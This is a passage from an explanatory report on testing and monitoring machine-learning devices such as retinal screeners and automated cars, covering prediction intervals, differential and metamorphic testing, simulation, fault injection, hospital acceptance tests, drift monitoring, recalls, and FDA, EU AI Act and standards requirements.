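The second is called a prediction interval. The multiplier *t* depends on the number of hospitals and is about 2.26 for ten. (Some statisticians use a slightly larger value, 2.31, for the prediction interval.)

Suppose ten hospitals have a mean sensitivity of 0.85, τ is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.017. The interval for the mean is 0.85 ± 2.26 × 0.017, or 0.81 to 0.89. For a new hospital, the calculation is

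0.85 ± 2.26 × √(0.05² + 0.017²) = 0.85 ± 0.12,

which gives about 0.73 to 0.97. A buyer who mistook the interval for the mean as a forecast would expect at least 81%, but the device could miss more than a quarter of the ill patients there. If the maker states a sensitivity of 80%, the same model implies that the device will fall short of it at nearly one new hospital in five.

Testing more hospitals can make the interval for the mean as narrow as desired, but the prediction interval here cannot shrink below about ±0.10 because the hospitals themselves differ by that much. Narrowing it further requires making the device less sensitive to local conditions or making those conditions more alike.

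Real analyses use a transformed scale, often the logarithm of the odds, log[*s*/(1 − *s*)], because a symmetrical interval sometimes extends above 1, the maximum possible sensitivity. Calculating the interval on that scale from the same figures and converting back gives about 0.69 to 0.94, so both ends of the simpler interval were too high.

The forecast also assumes that the new hospital belongs to the same population as the ten. If all ten are large teaching hospitals, the interval does not apply to a rural clinic. Ten hospitals give only a rough estimate of τ. A measured value of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.09, even if each hospital's result is exact.

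### Comparing two implementations

Collecting correct answers from many sites is slow, but some tests don't need them. Differential testing, for example, gives two implementations the same inputs and looks for disagreements, a method that exposed faulty operations in Apple's and Huawei's software. The two implementations might be the old and new versions of a device, or the original model and its converted copy on a phone. A hosted language model can be compared with a trusted copy in the same way.

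The procedure has to start with a tolerance, so that harmless rounding differences don't count as disagreements. The hard part is then finding the cause of the disagreements that remain. To compare accelerators from five makers, Wen and colleagues recorded the output of every operation on each chip and compared the records in order to find the first operation whose results diverged. This let them examine one operation instead of a whole model of 1,000 operations. The work takes a lot of computing, between 277 and 412 hours on each chip for 100,000 models.

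Comparing implementations can only reveal faults in what the tests run. The models that ran successfully on the NVIDIA chip used 397 of PyTorch's 488 operations, so a fault in any of the other 91 would have gone unnoticed. The comparison also misses errors that both implementations share, such as the false alarms common to the two chest X-ray products. When two implementations disagree, somebody still has to find out which, if either, is right.

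Researchers have also searched for difficult inputs by finding those on which models disagree. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) describes DeepXplore, which combines this approach, called differential testing, with neuron coverage, a measure of how many of a network's internal units the test inputs activate. Neuron coverage is based on a practice in conventional software, where testers check that every part of the code has run. But a neural network runs the same code for every input, and NIST considers it far from clear that activating more units has much to do with safety.

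### Changing an input in a known way

Another approach, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, needs only one implementation. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the answers are related as expected. For example, making a retinal photograph slightly brighter should not change the diagnosis, and mirroring a street scene should move a detected pedestrian from the left to the right. The tester can count how many pairs of answers fail this check without knowing the correct labels, whereas Cidon's instability measure requires one for every photograph.

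Such tests are good at exposing a model's reliance on irrelevant details. Examples include DeGrave's swap of the letters on two X-rays and the shift in recorded times of day that changed the kidney model's predictions. The tests can also show how much change a model tolerates, if the tester increases the change in small steps and notes when the answers begin to differ.

However, a model that labels every patient healthy would pass all the tests in which the answer should stay the same, so passing them does not show that a model is accurate. An alteration can also remove evidence needed for the diagnosis, as when a strong blur hides small lesions. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* notes that some artificially generated images were not realistic enough to test real systems. The retrained copies of ResNet-50 also showed that a model that tolerates one kind of alteration may not tolerate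 another.

Fuzzing means sending a system large numbers of random or malformed inputs. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* recommends it for finding security weaknesses and testing robustness. Fuzzing might show that a damaged image file crashes the program, but it doesn't measure how often clinics will receive such files.

### Simulation

Some conditions are too dangerous or too rare to test in the real world. In a simulator, a tester can place a pedestrian behind a parked van at dusk, then repeat the scene with a faster car or heavier rain. A simulator can also run whole sequences of events, which testers need to find failures like the one with the hidden police officer.

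The tester still has to choose among an enormous number of scenes. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) use combinatorial designs for factors with a few distinct values, then search automatically for scenes in which the car breaks a requirement. The search needs a number to reduce. If the car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, for instance, that number can be its distance from the nearest one. The program can vary the speeds and positions slightly, keep the changes that bring the car closer, and continue until the distance falls below two metres.

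According to NIST, Klück and colleagues (2023) compared such search methods with combinatorial and random tests of automated driving functions. All three methods found faults, but only combinatorial tests that covered every combination of three values found all the types of fault in every experiment. This favours combinatorial tests for finding many kinds of fault, although a search can be better at finding the worst version of one fault because it can adjust speeds and distances continuously.

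Neither approach gives a failure rate for real roads. A search deliberately seeks out scenes that cause failures, so the share of its scenes that end badly doesn't indicate the share of real trips that would. A simulator also contains only what its developers put in. If its rain does not scatter light as real rain does, or its virtual camera leaves out the image processing that made results differ so much between phones, a car may pass in simulation and fail on real roads. Testers can check the simulator by repeating a sample of its scenes on a test track and comparing the car's behaviour.

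### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, the tester deliberately disables or corrupts one part of the device and watches how the rest responds. For example, the tester might disconnect the network halfway through an upload, freeze a camera on its last picture, flip a bit in memory or remove a marker from a chat template. The device should then stop, switch to a safe alternative or display an error. It is dangerous for the device to give an ordinary-looking answer instead, as happened when Apple's software replaced an invalid result with zero.

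The method is well suited to finding failures in the connections between components, which accuracy tests seldom exercise. By slowing the connection in a laboratory, Google could have seen the effect of slow uploads before nurses in Thailand did. But the tester has to think of each fault in advance. The results also show only what happens after a fault, so estimating the overall risk requires data on how often such faults occur.

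Testers can also inject faults to measure how good a test is. They make many copies of a program, plant one small error in each and count how many faulty copies the test detects. Birkemeyer and colleagues (2022) did this with driver-assistance software and found that choosing scenarios by the combinations they covered detected about as many planted errors with much less testing. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so a high score doesn't prove that a test would detect most real faults.

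### How often developers test elsewhere

External validation is still uncommon in much of medical imaging. *From promise to practice* (Fotis, Lalwani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 432 studies of AI in abdominal radiology published between 2019 and 2024. Of more than 220 that validated a model, fewer than 20% did so on external data. The true share may be lower, because the category in the review's summary table is "external or multi-center datasets", and a study can use several centres without keeping any of them out of development.

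The figure is also approximate because Fotis and colleagues searched one database with a single query and did not assess the quality of the studies. Their sample consists of published research, much of it on models that no hospital uses, so the figure is not an estimate for products on the market. The result is in the same direction as that of the review of brain-tumour studies.

Even externally validated studies often have just one outside site. One site can reveal a serious problem, as it did for the neck-fracture model, but it isn't enough to estimate the variation between sites. Calculating a prediction interval requires several sites, preferably ten or more. Makers could calculate one far more often if they published results for each site instead of a single pooled figure.

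### The objection that the world is open

A more basic objection is that no finite test can cover everything a device may encounter, because roads, patients and equipment keep changing and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. The combinatorial argument, that failures involve few factors and so a limited number of tests will find them, only works for factors the testers have listed. Statistical sampling does not need a complete list, but it needs cases drawn from the conditions in which the device will work, and testers cannot sample next year's conditions.

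One option is to limit the conditions in which the device is meant to operate, called its operational design domain, and have it reject everything else. Poretschkin and colleagues treat detecting inputs outside the intended range as a separate subject for testing. Restricting use in this way works well for a retinal device, because software can check which camera is connected, but less well for a car, whose surroundings can change without notice.

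Another response is to accept that testing will never be complete and plan for what it misses. Poretschkin and colleagues say that a review of coverage can never be conclusive for open-world uses, and they require developers to plan for new situations that arise in operation, for example by logging them. Developers can also use logs to estimate roughly how often new kinds of situation will appear. If *n*₁ kinds of situation have occurred exactly once in *N* trips, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind is about *n*₁/*N* (the Good–Turing estimate). With 40 such kinds in 10,000 trips, the chance is about 0.4%. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week would initially meet something new on about 2,000 of them.

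The estimate shows why a device in an open environment needs a safe response to situations it has never encountered, although most of them would probably be harmless and the estimate does not identify the exceptions. A tester can check that response by withholding some kinds of situations from the developers until the final test. If the car stops safely for most of the obstacles its developers never saw, there is some reason to expect it to do the same on the road.

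## Checks on site, monitoring after updates, and legal duties

A maker's tests cannot reproduce every clinic or road, so buyers have to do some checks themselves. They can test a device on their own equipment before using it, monitor it afterwards, and test it again when something changes. Most legal duties fall on makers, although some problems are visible only where the device is used.

### An acceptance test, step by step

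An acceptance test is a test on the buyer's own equipment and data before a device goes into use. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a retinal screening device with a stated sensitivity of 87%. Staff first record the exact camera, the software versions of both camera and device, the threshold and the strictness of the image check, then compare this configuration with the conditions on the label. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, recommends that buyers also ask whose data the maker used, who else has the device, and whether those users have similar patients and working conditions (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

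The hospital then collects a local sample of photographs from consecutive past patients, covering every camera and operator and including poor-quality images. Experts grade the photographs without seeing the device's answers. If the sample has too few ill patients, the hospital can add more from older records, but it can then no longer read the share of alerts that are correct directly from the sample.

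The hospital sets the pass criteria before anyone runs the device, because people can easily find reasons to excuse a disappointing result once they have seen it. The table shows how two criteria would work for a good device (true sensitivity 87%) and a poor one (75%).

| Ill patients in the sample | Device passes if it finds | Good device fails | Poor device passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 81 | 3% of the time | 10% of the time |
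| 20 | at least 16 | 11% of the time | 41% of the time |

A test with only 20 ill patients gives little protection against a poor device. The criteria should also include specificity and practical limits, such as the share of photographs rejected and the time to a result. The device in the Thai clinics would have met a demanding standard for accuracy, but it rejected too many images to meet even a lenient limit.

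The next check is silent running, also called shadow deployment. The device processes every new patient's images while staff work as usual without seeing its results. This tests the device with the real cameras, network and patients without affecting anyone's care. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among the methods the FDA is considering for makers to confirm that a device works in clinical conditions. A hospital can use the same method.

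Silent running cannot show how staff will respond to the results, so a hospital may follow it with a short trial on one ward. It also raises an ethical problem if the hidden results show a disease that the doctors missed. To protect patients, the hospital can have a specialist review cases where the device and the doctors disagree, soon after the doctors have made their decision. These reviews also supply some of the correct answers needed to test the device.

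The hospital decides who can switch the device off. Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending the device across a unit, and putting it back into use. A nurse at the bedside may need to override a result at once, while putting the device back into use requires someone who can judge whether the repair worked. Schabacker also doubts that a required human check gives much protection if the reviewer only glances at the image. A hospital can test its reviewers by including past cases with known device errors in a training session and counting how many errors they catch.

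### Monitoring when true outcomes arrive late

Drift is a change in a device's data or performance after installation. It can be gradual, as when a population ages, or sudden, as when a hospital replaces a scanner. The most direct way to detect it is to compare the device's answers with confirmed diagnoses, but a patient with a negative retinal result may not return for a year, so hospitals also need earlier signals.

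| Signal | When available | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as camera type, brightness and patients' ages | At once | New equipment or a different mix of patients | A change in the correct answer for the same image |
| Share of patients flagged or images rejected | Within days or weeks | A jump in scores or a fault in the camera | More missed cases of a rare disease |
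| Stored cases run through the device again | Whenever staff choose | Changes in the model, its software or its number format | Changes in cameras, patients or staff |
| Regular images of a standard test object | At once | Changes in the camera or scanner | Changes in patients |
| Disagreements between staff and device | Within days | Errors that staff notice | Errors that staff make too |
| Confirmed diagnoses | After weeks to years | Actual missed cases and false alarms | Errors in patients who never return |

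Suppose a device examines 1,000 patients a month and normally flags 100. If that number varied only by chance, it would stay between about 72 and 128 in nearly every month. A jump like the one in Grampian, where a software upgrade to the mammography machines more than doubled the recall rate, would stand out within the first month.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and the device begins to find 13 of them instead of 17. It flags 96 patients a month instead of 100, which looks like ordinary variation. Two months of confirmed diagnoses would probably expose the problem, but the diagnoses may take a year to arrive. In the meantime, experts could regrade a random sample of unflagged patients. But only 7 of the 904 unflagged patients are ill, so they would have to regrade about 130 to find one missed case.

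Later outcomes can also be misleading if staff act on the alerts. A patient who gets antibiotics early because of a sepsis alert may never develop sepsis, and the alert then counts as false. A successful device can therefore appear to get worse. Hospitals can reduce but not eliminate this problem by recording what staff did after each alert.

Another proposal is to check each patient instead of monthly totals. Paragon Health Institute's *A Safety Proposal for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes Digital Similarity Analysis, a voluntary scheme in which software compares a patient's data with the device's training and test data before the doctor uses the device. If the patient is an outlier, the doctor can avoid the device, seek a second check or give the result less weight. The maker would run the comparison, so its training data would stay confidential. The scheme would help with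 unfamiliar cameras and unusual patients, but not when an ordinary-looking image calls for a different answer, for example because the grading criteria have changed. Somebody would also have to decide how different a patient must be to count as an outlier, and the announcement gives no test results.

### Retesting after a change

A hospital needs to retest after any change to the model, the scanner or the software around them, even if the maker calls the change minor. After a change to the model version or number format, the hospital can rerun stored cases to see which answers have changed. Stored cases can't test a new scanner or new scanner software because they came from the old equipment, so the hospital needs images of a test object and a period of silent running to check the threshold.

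This only works if the hospital knows about the change. A purchase contract can require the maker to announce updates in advance, number every version and keep the previous one available. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) also calls for strict version control, drift detection and predefined conditions that trigger a new validation.

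Devices built on another company's language model are harder to control, because that company may change the model without involving the device maker. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product. Testing these devices once after each announced update would not be enough. After the faults of 2025, for example, Anthropic said it would continuously test the production systems that serve its models.

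### What recalls show

In the United States, a recall often means a correction at the customer's site, such as a software update, rather than removal of the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's records for 950 AI devices. The search found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%), and 79 of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance.

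The total of 182 is larger than the number of separate problems because the researchers counted every pairing of a recall number and a device. One fault in a component shared by three devices could count three times. According to the makers, 109 of the recalls concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 concerned delays or loss of function. Most of the others involved physical or biochemical hazards. These categories don't show how often the trained model was at fault, since a bad sensor can also cause a measurement error.

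Lee and colleagues say the 43% is about double the rate for all devices cleared in the same way. AI devices are newer, which may explain part of the difference. A device cleared in late 2023 had been on the market for only about a year when the researchers looked, so any recall had to be early. Their estimates of the share of devices still without a recall, which allow for this, are 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. The chance of a first recall was 3.4% in the first year, about 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that. Recalls cluster early, but the 43% is not the chance that a new device will be recalled.

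Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall in this study. A later study provides weaker evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But after accounting for other differences, the researchers estimated rates of 4.9% and 3.7% for a typical device after one year, with wide and overlapping ranges.

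The clearest result in Ren's study is that makers had recalled products combining software with a physical device more often (29 of 239, or 12.1%) than software-only products (14 of 664, or 2.1%). After adjustment for other factors, the difference was still more than fourfold. Combined products have more parts that can fail, but makers may also be fixing software-only products with updates that they do not label as recalls. Lee and colleagues list such updates as a gap in their own data.

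Ren and colleagues also found an association between reports of usage problems and recalls. Twelve of the 31 devices with such reports had been recalled. However, the researchers recorded only whether a report existed by the end of the study, not whether it came before the recall. Some reports may describe the same fault that led to the recall, so the association does not show that the reports would have given an early warning.

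Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. If a device misses more patients at only a few hospitals, the problem may go unnoticed and the device may never be recalled, while a widely sold device has many users who can report problems. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest investor pressure as one reason, but larger sales could produce the same pattern.

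### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where the tips of their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added a machine-learning algorithm to the device. According to Reuters, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years the device was on the market before the addition. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. In most of the reports, the system allegedly showed instruments in the wrong place.

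Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery and are suing in Texas. One suit claims the device was arguably safer before the change. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* also reports an allegation that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries.

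The reports cannot settle the matter, because anyone can file one without proof, they may be incomplete, and the FDA does not intend them to establish causes. The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but the figures do not include the number of operations, which may have risen too. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead people to report events they would otherwise have ignored. A fair comparison would measure the error in the displayed position on the same instruments, with and without the algorithm.

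FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a software version that displayed the wrong tip position for one type of curette, a scraping instrument. The recall covered 141 units, and Acclarent told customers to stop using that curette with the system until they had installed the next version. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI or any patient. Because the fault depended on one software version and one type of instrument, checking every supported instrument after the update would probably have revealed it.

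### How few devices have outcome studies

A device can be accurate without helping patients, for instance if doctors ignore its results or would have found the disease anyway. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence of benefit from all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. In most of the other trials, the main measure was accuracy or a similar substitute.

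The figure of three is probably too low. The researchers took most trial links from the FDA's summary pages, which describe the evidence at the time of clearance and so tend to omit later trials. They added an automated literature search but did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage may not be specific to AI. Even ten times that number would cover only about 2% of the devices.

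Even buyers who want only evidence of accuracy often lack the details they need. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. The public summaries gave the study sites for only 127 of them (18.4%). The median was four sites, which is too few to predict the result at a new hospital with any precision.

### Reporting networks and the ECRI plan

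US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but reporting other malfunctions is voluntary. In August 2026, ECRI extended its reporting network to AI tools (ECRI, 2026). In its survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality and safety, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. The survey was small and also covered general tools such as note-taking software. Still, the high share of unsure answers suggests that a network based on voluntary reports will miss many errors.

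ECRI's plan with the FDA would measure performance directly. Schabacker described it in November 2026, and ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. ECRI will recruit hospitals across the country, analyse 12 months of performance data from their AI devices and publish the results in an online monitoring tool. It will also test selected devices in its laboratory. By the time of the announcement, the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

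Recruitment runs until March 2027, so if the 12 months start afterwards, the full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028. Much will depend on how hospitals establish the correct answers, which the announcement does not explain. The participants may also be unrepresentative, because a hospital that can supply a year of usable data probably already monitors its devices better than most. If ECRI publishes results for each site and configuration, other hospitals could look for one like their own, which would be much more useful to them than an average for each product.

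### What the FDA asks of makers

The FDA reviews a device before sale, but its rules do not require hospitals to test it on their own patients. Its guidance documents are nonbinding recommendations to makers. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final FDA guidance, allows a maker to agree with the agency in advance on a plan for future changes. The plan has to describe each change, how the maker will develop, test and introduce it, and its likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

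For example, a maker of retinal software might plan to support another camera and state in advance how many patients it will test and what sensitivity the device must reach. Such plans can speed up repairs, but they also allow a device to change without a new FDA review, which gives hospitals another reason to retest after updates. Some changes still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and the current version dates from August 2025.

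The broader guidance on managing a device throughout its life, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". It includes a sample model card, a short standard description of a model that could give buyers some of the details now missing from public summaries. FDA's plan for fiscal 2026 put the guidance on the lower-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made it one of its top priorities for the following 12 months.

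For devices based on generative AI, there is only a discussion paper, which FDA (2026) published in August. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before devices are sold in return for more monitoring afterwards. This makes sense only if the monitoring can detect errors soon enough, which is doubtful for many uses because diagnoses take time to confirm.

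### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many medical devices and some uses of face recognition. Several articles bear directly on differences between places:

- Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires.
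- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, including resilience to faults in its surroundings. The maker must state the accuracy in the instructions.
- Article 26 requires organisations that use a system to monitor it. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data suit the purpose. If they suspect a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the maker.
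- Article 72 requires makers to collect and analyse performance data after sale.

The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Like the FDA's scheme, it exempts certain changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, existing medical device law still requires makers to issue safety notices when they correct a device in use. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices for 39 of the 903 devices they studied.

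Article 10 would give a hospital grounds to ask whether a product's data included patients and equipment like the hospital's own. But the article sets no minimum number of sites, and the phrase "as far as the purpose requires" is open to dispute. A maker could argue that data from four large hospitals represent hospitals in general.

### Rules for automated vehicles

Carmakers do not need federal approval before selling a car in the US. They certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect. A maker that identifies such a defect must report it within five working days. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. States can add their own conditions. California requires a permit for driverless service, and the application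 must specify the operational design domain.

This system relies heavily on finding faults on the road. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June recall, which shows that filing a remedy does not prove the fault is fixed. NHTSA can investigate whether a remedy worked, as it did for the school buses, but it does not normally test new software before the maker installs it.

European rules put more of the checking before sale. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval system. A 2022 EU regulation requires makers of fully automated driving systems to define the conditions of use, demonstrate safety in a range of scenarios and report safety-critical events after approval. Approval tests cannot include every way a road crew might close a lane, so reports from the road matter under both systems.

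### Technical standards

Laws usually state a goal and leave the method to technical standards. Under the AI Act, a maker that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The main international standards for the devices discussed here are listed below.

| Standard | Subject |
|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Managing the risks of medical devices, including after sale |
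| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining medical device software |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI within an organisation |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring the performance of models that sort cases into classes |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Assessing the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 19795 series | Testing face recognition and other biometric systems |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |
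| ISO 21448 | Hazards from a vehicle system that works as built but cannot handle the situation |
| UL 4600 | Building a documented safety case for autonomous products |

ISO 21448 fits many of the failures described earlier. A car that detects flood water and slows without stopping may have no broken part, so a standard limited to faults could miss the hazard. Most of these documents prescribe a process or a measurement method, and none sets a minimum sensitivity for retinal screening or a maximum number of wrong lane entries. A certificate therefore shows that a company followed a method, but a buyer still needs the test results to judge how well the device performs.

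### Who should pay for local testing

The maker is the best candidate to pay for tests that are the same for every customer, because it profits from the sale, knows the model and can spread the cost. These tests should cover every supported camera or scanner, since it is unfair to expect a hospital to discover that a licensed product works badly on images from Philips devices. But the maker also stands to gain from a good result, and it cannot see how nurses at a particular clinic take photographs.

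The hospital can see this, and it decides how the device fits into its work. But leaving the whole cost to hospitals would favour large ones. If an acceptance test costs $50,000, a hospital that screens 50,000 people a year pays $1 per person screened in the first year, while one that screens 1,000 pays $50. Paragon Health Institute warns that high consulting fees could create a divide between well-financed health systems and hospitals that are rural or serve many poor patients. The institute promotes its own alternative, but its concern is reasonable. The smaller hospital also sees too few ill patients to test the device reliably. If 20 of the 1,000 people it screens in a year are ill, a test that uses the whole year's patients would still pass a poor device 41% of the time.

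A shared laboratory would avoid duplicate testing. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory already test face recognition independently, and ECRI's planned tests could do the same for some medical devices. A laboratory can compare competing products on the same cases and keep its images secret so that makers cannot train on them. However, it has to repeat its tests after major updates, and it cannot test a clinic's lighting, network or staff. If makers pay the fees, they should not be able to choose the laboratory or withhold the results.

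The fairest division is for makers to fund tests of each supported configuration, an independent laboratory to carry them out, and hospitals to check only what is local. A small hospital could then test its installation on stored cases from the laboratory, photograph a test object, and run the device silently for a few weeks to count rejected images and alerts. None of these checks needs many ill patients. The hospital could also pool its confirmed cases with those of similar hospitals that use the same equipment, though pooled results can hide a problem at one of them.

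Even with this arrangement, a small hospital could not estimate the device's sensitivity in its own patients very precisely. Where a missed case could be fatal, the hospital should keep a clinician's independent reading for every patient until the pooled results are good enough, even though this removes much of the device's saving. Public funding for the laboratory and the pooled data would be easiest to justify for small hospitals, because they often have the fewest specialists and the most to gain from a device that works.
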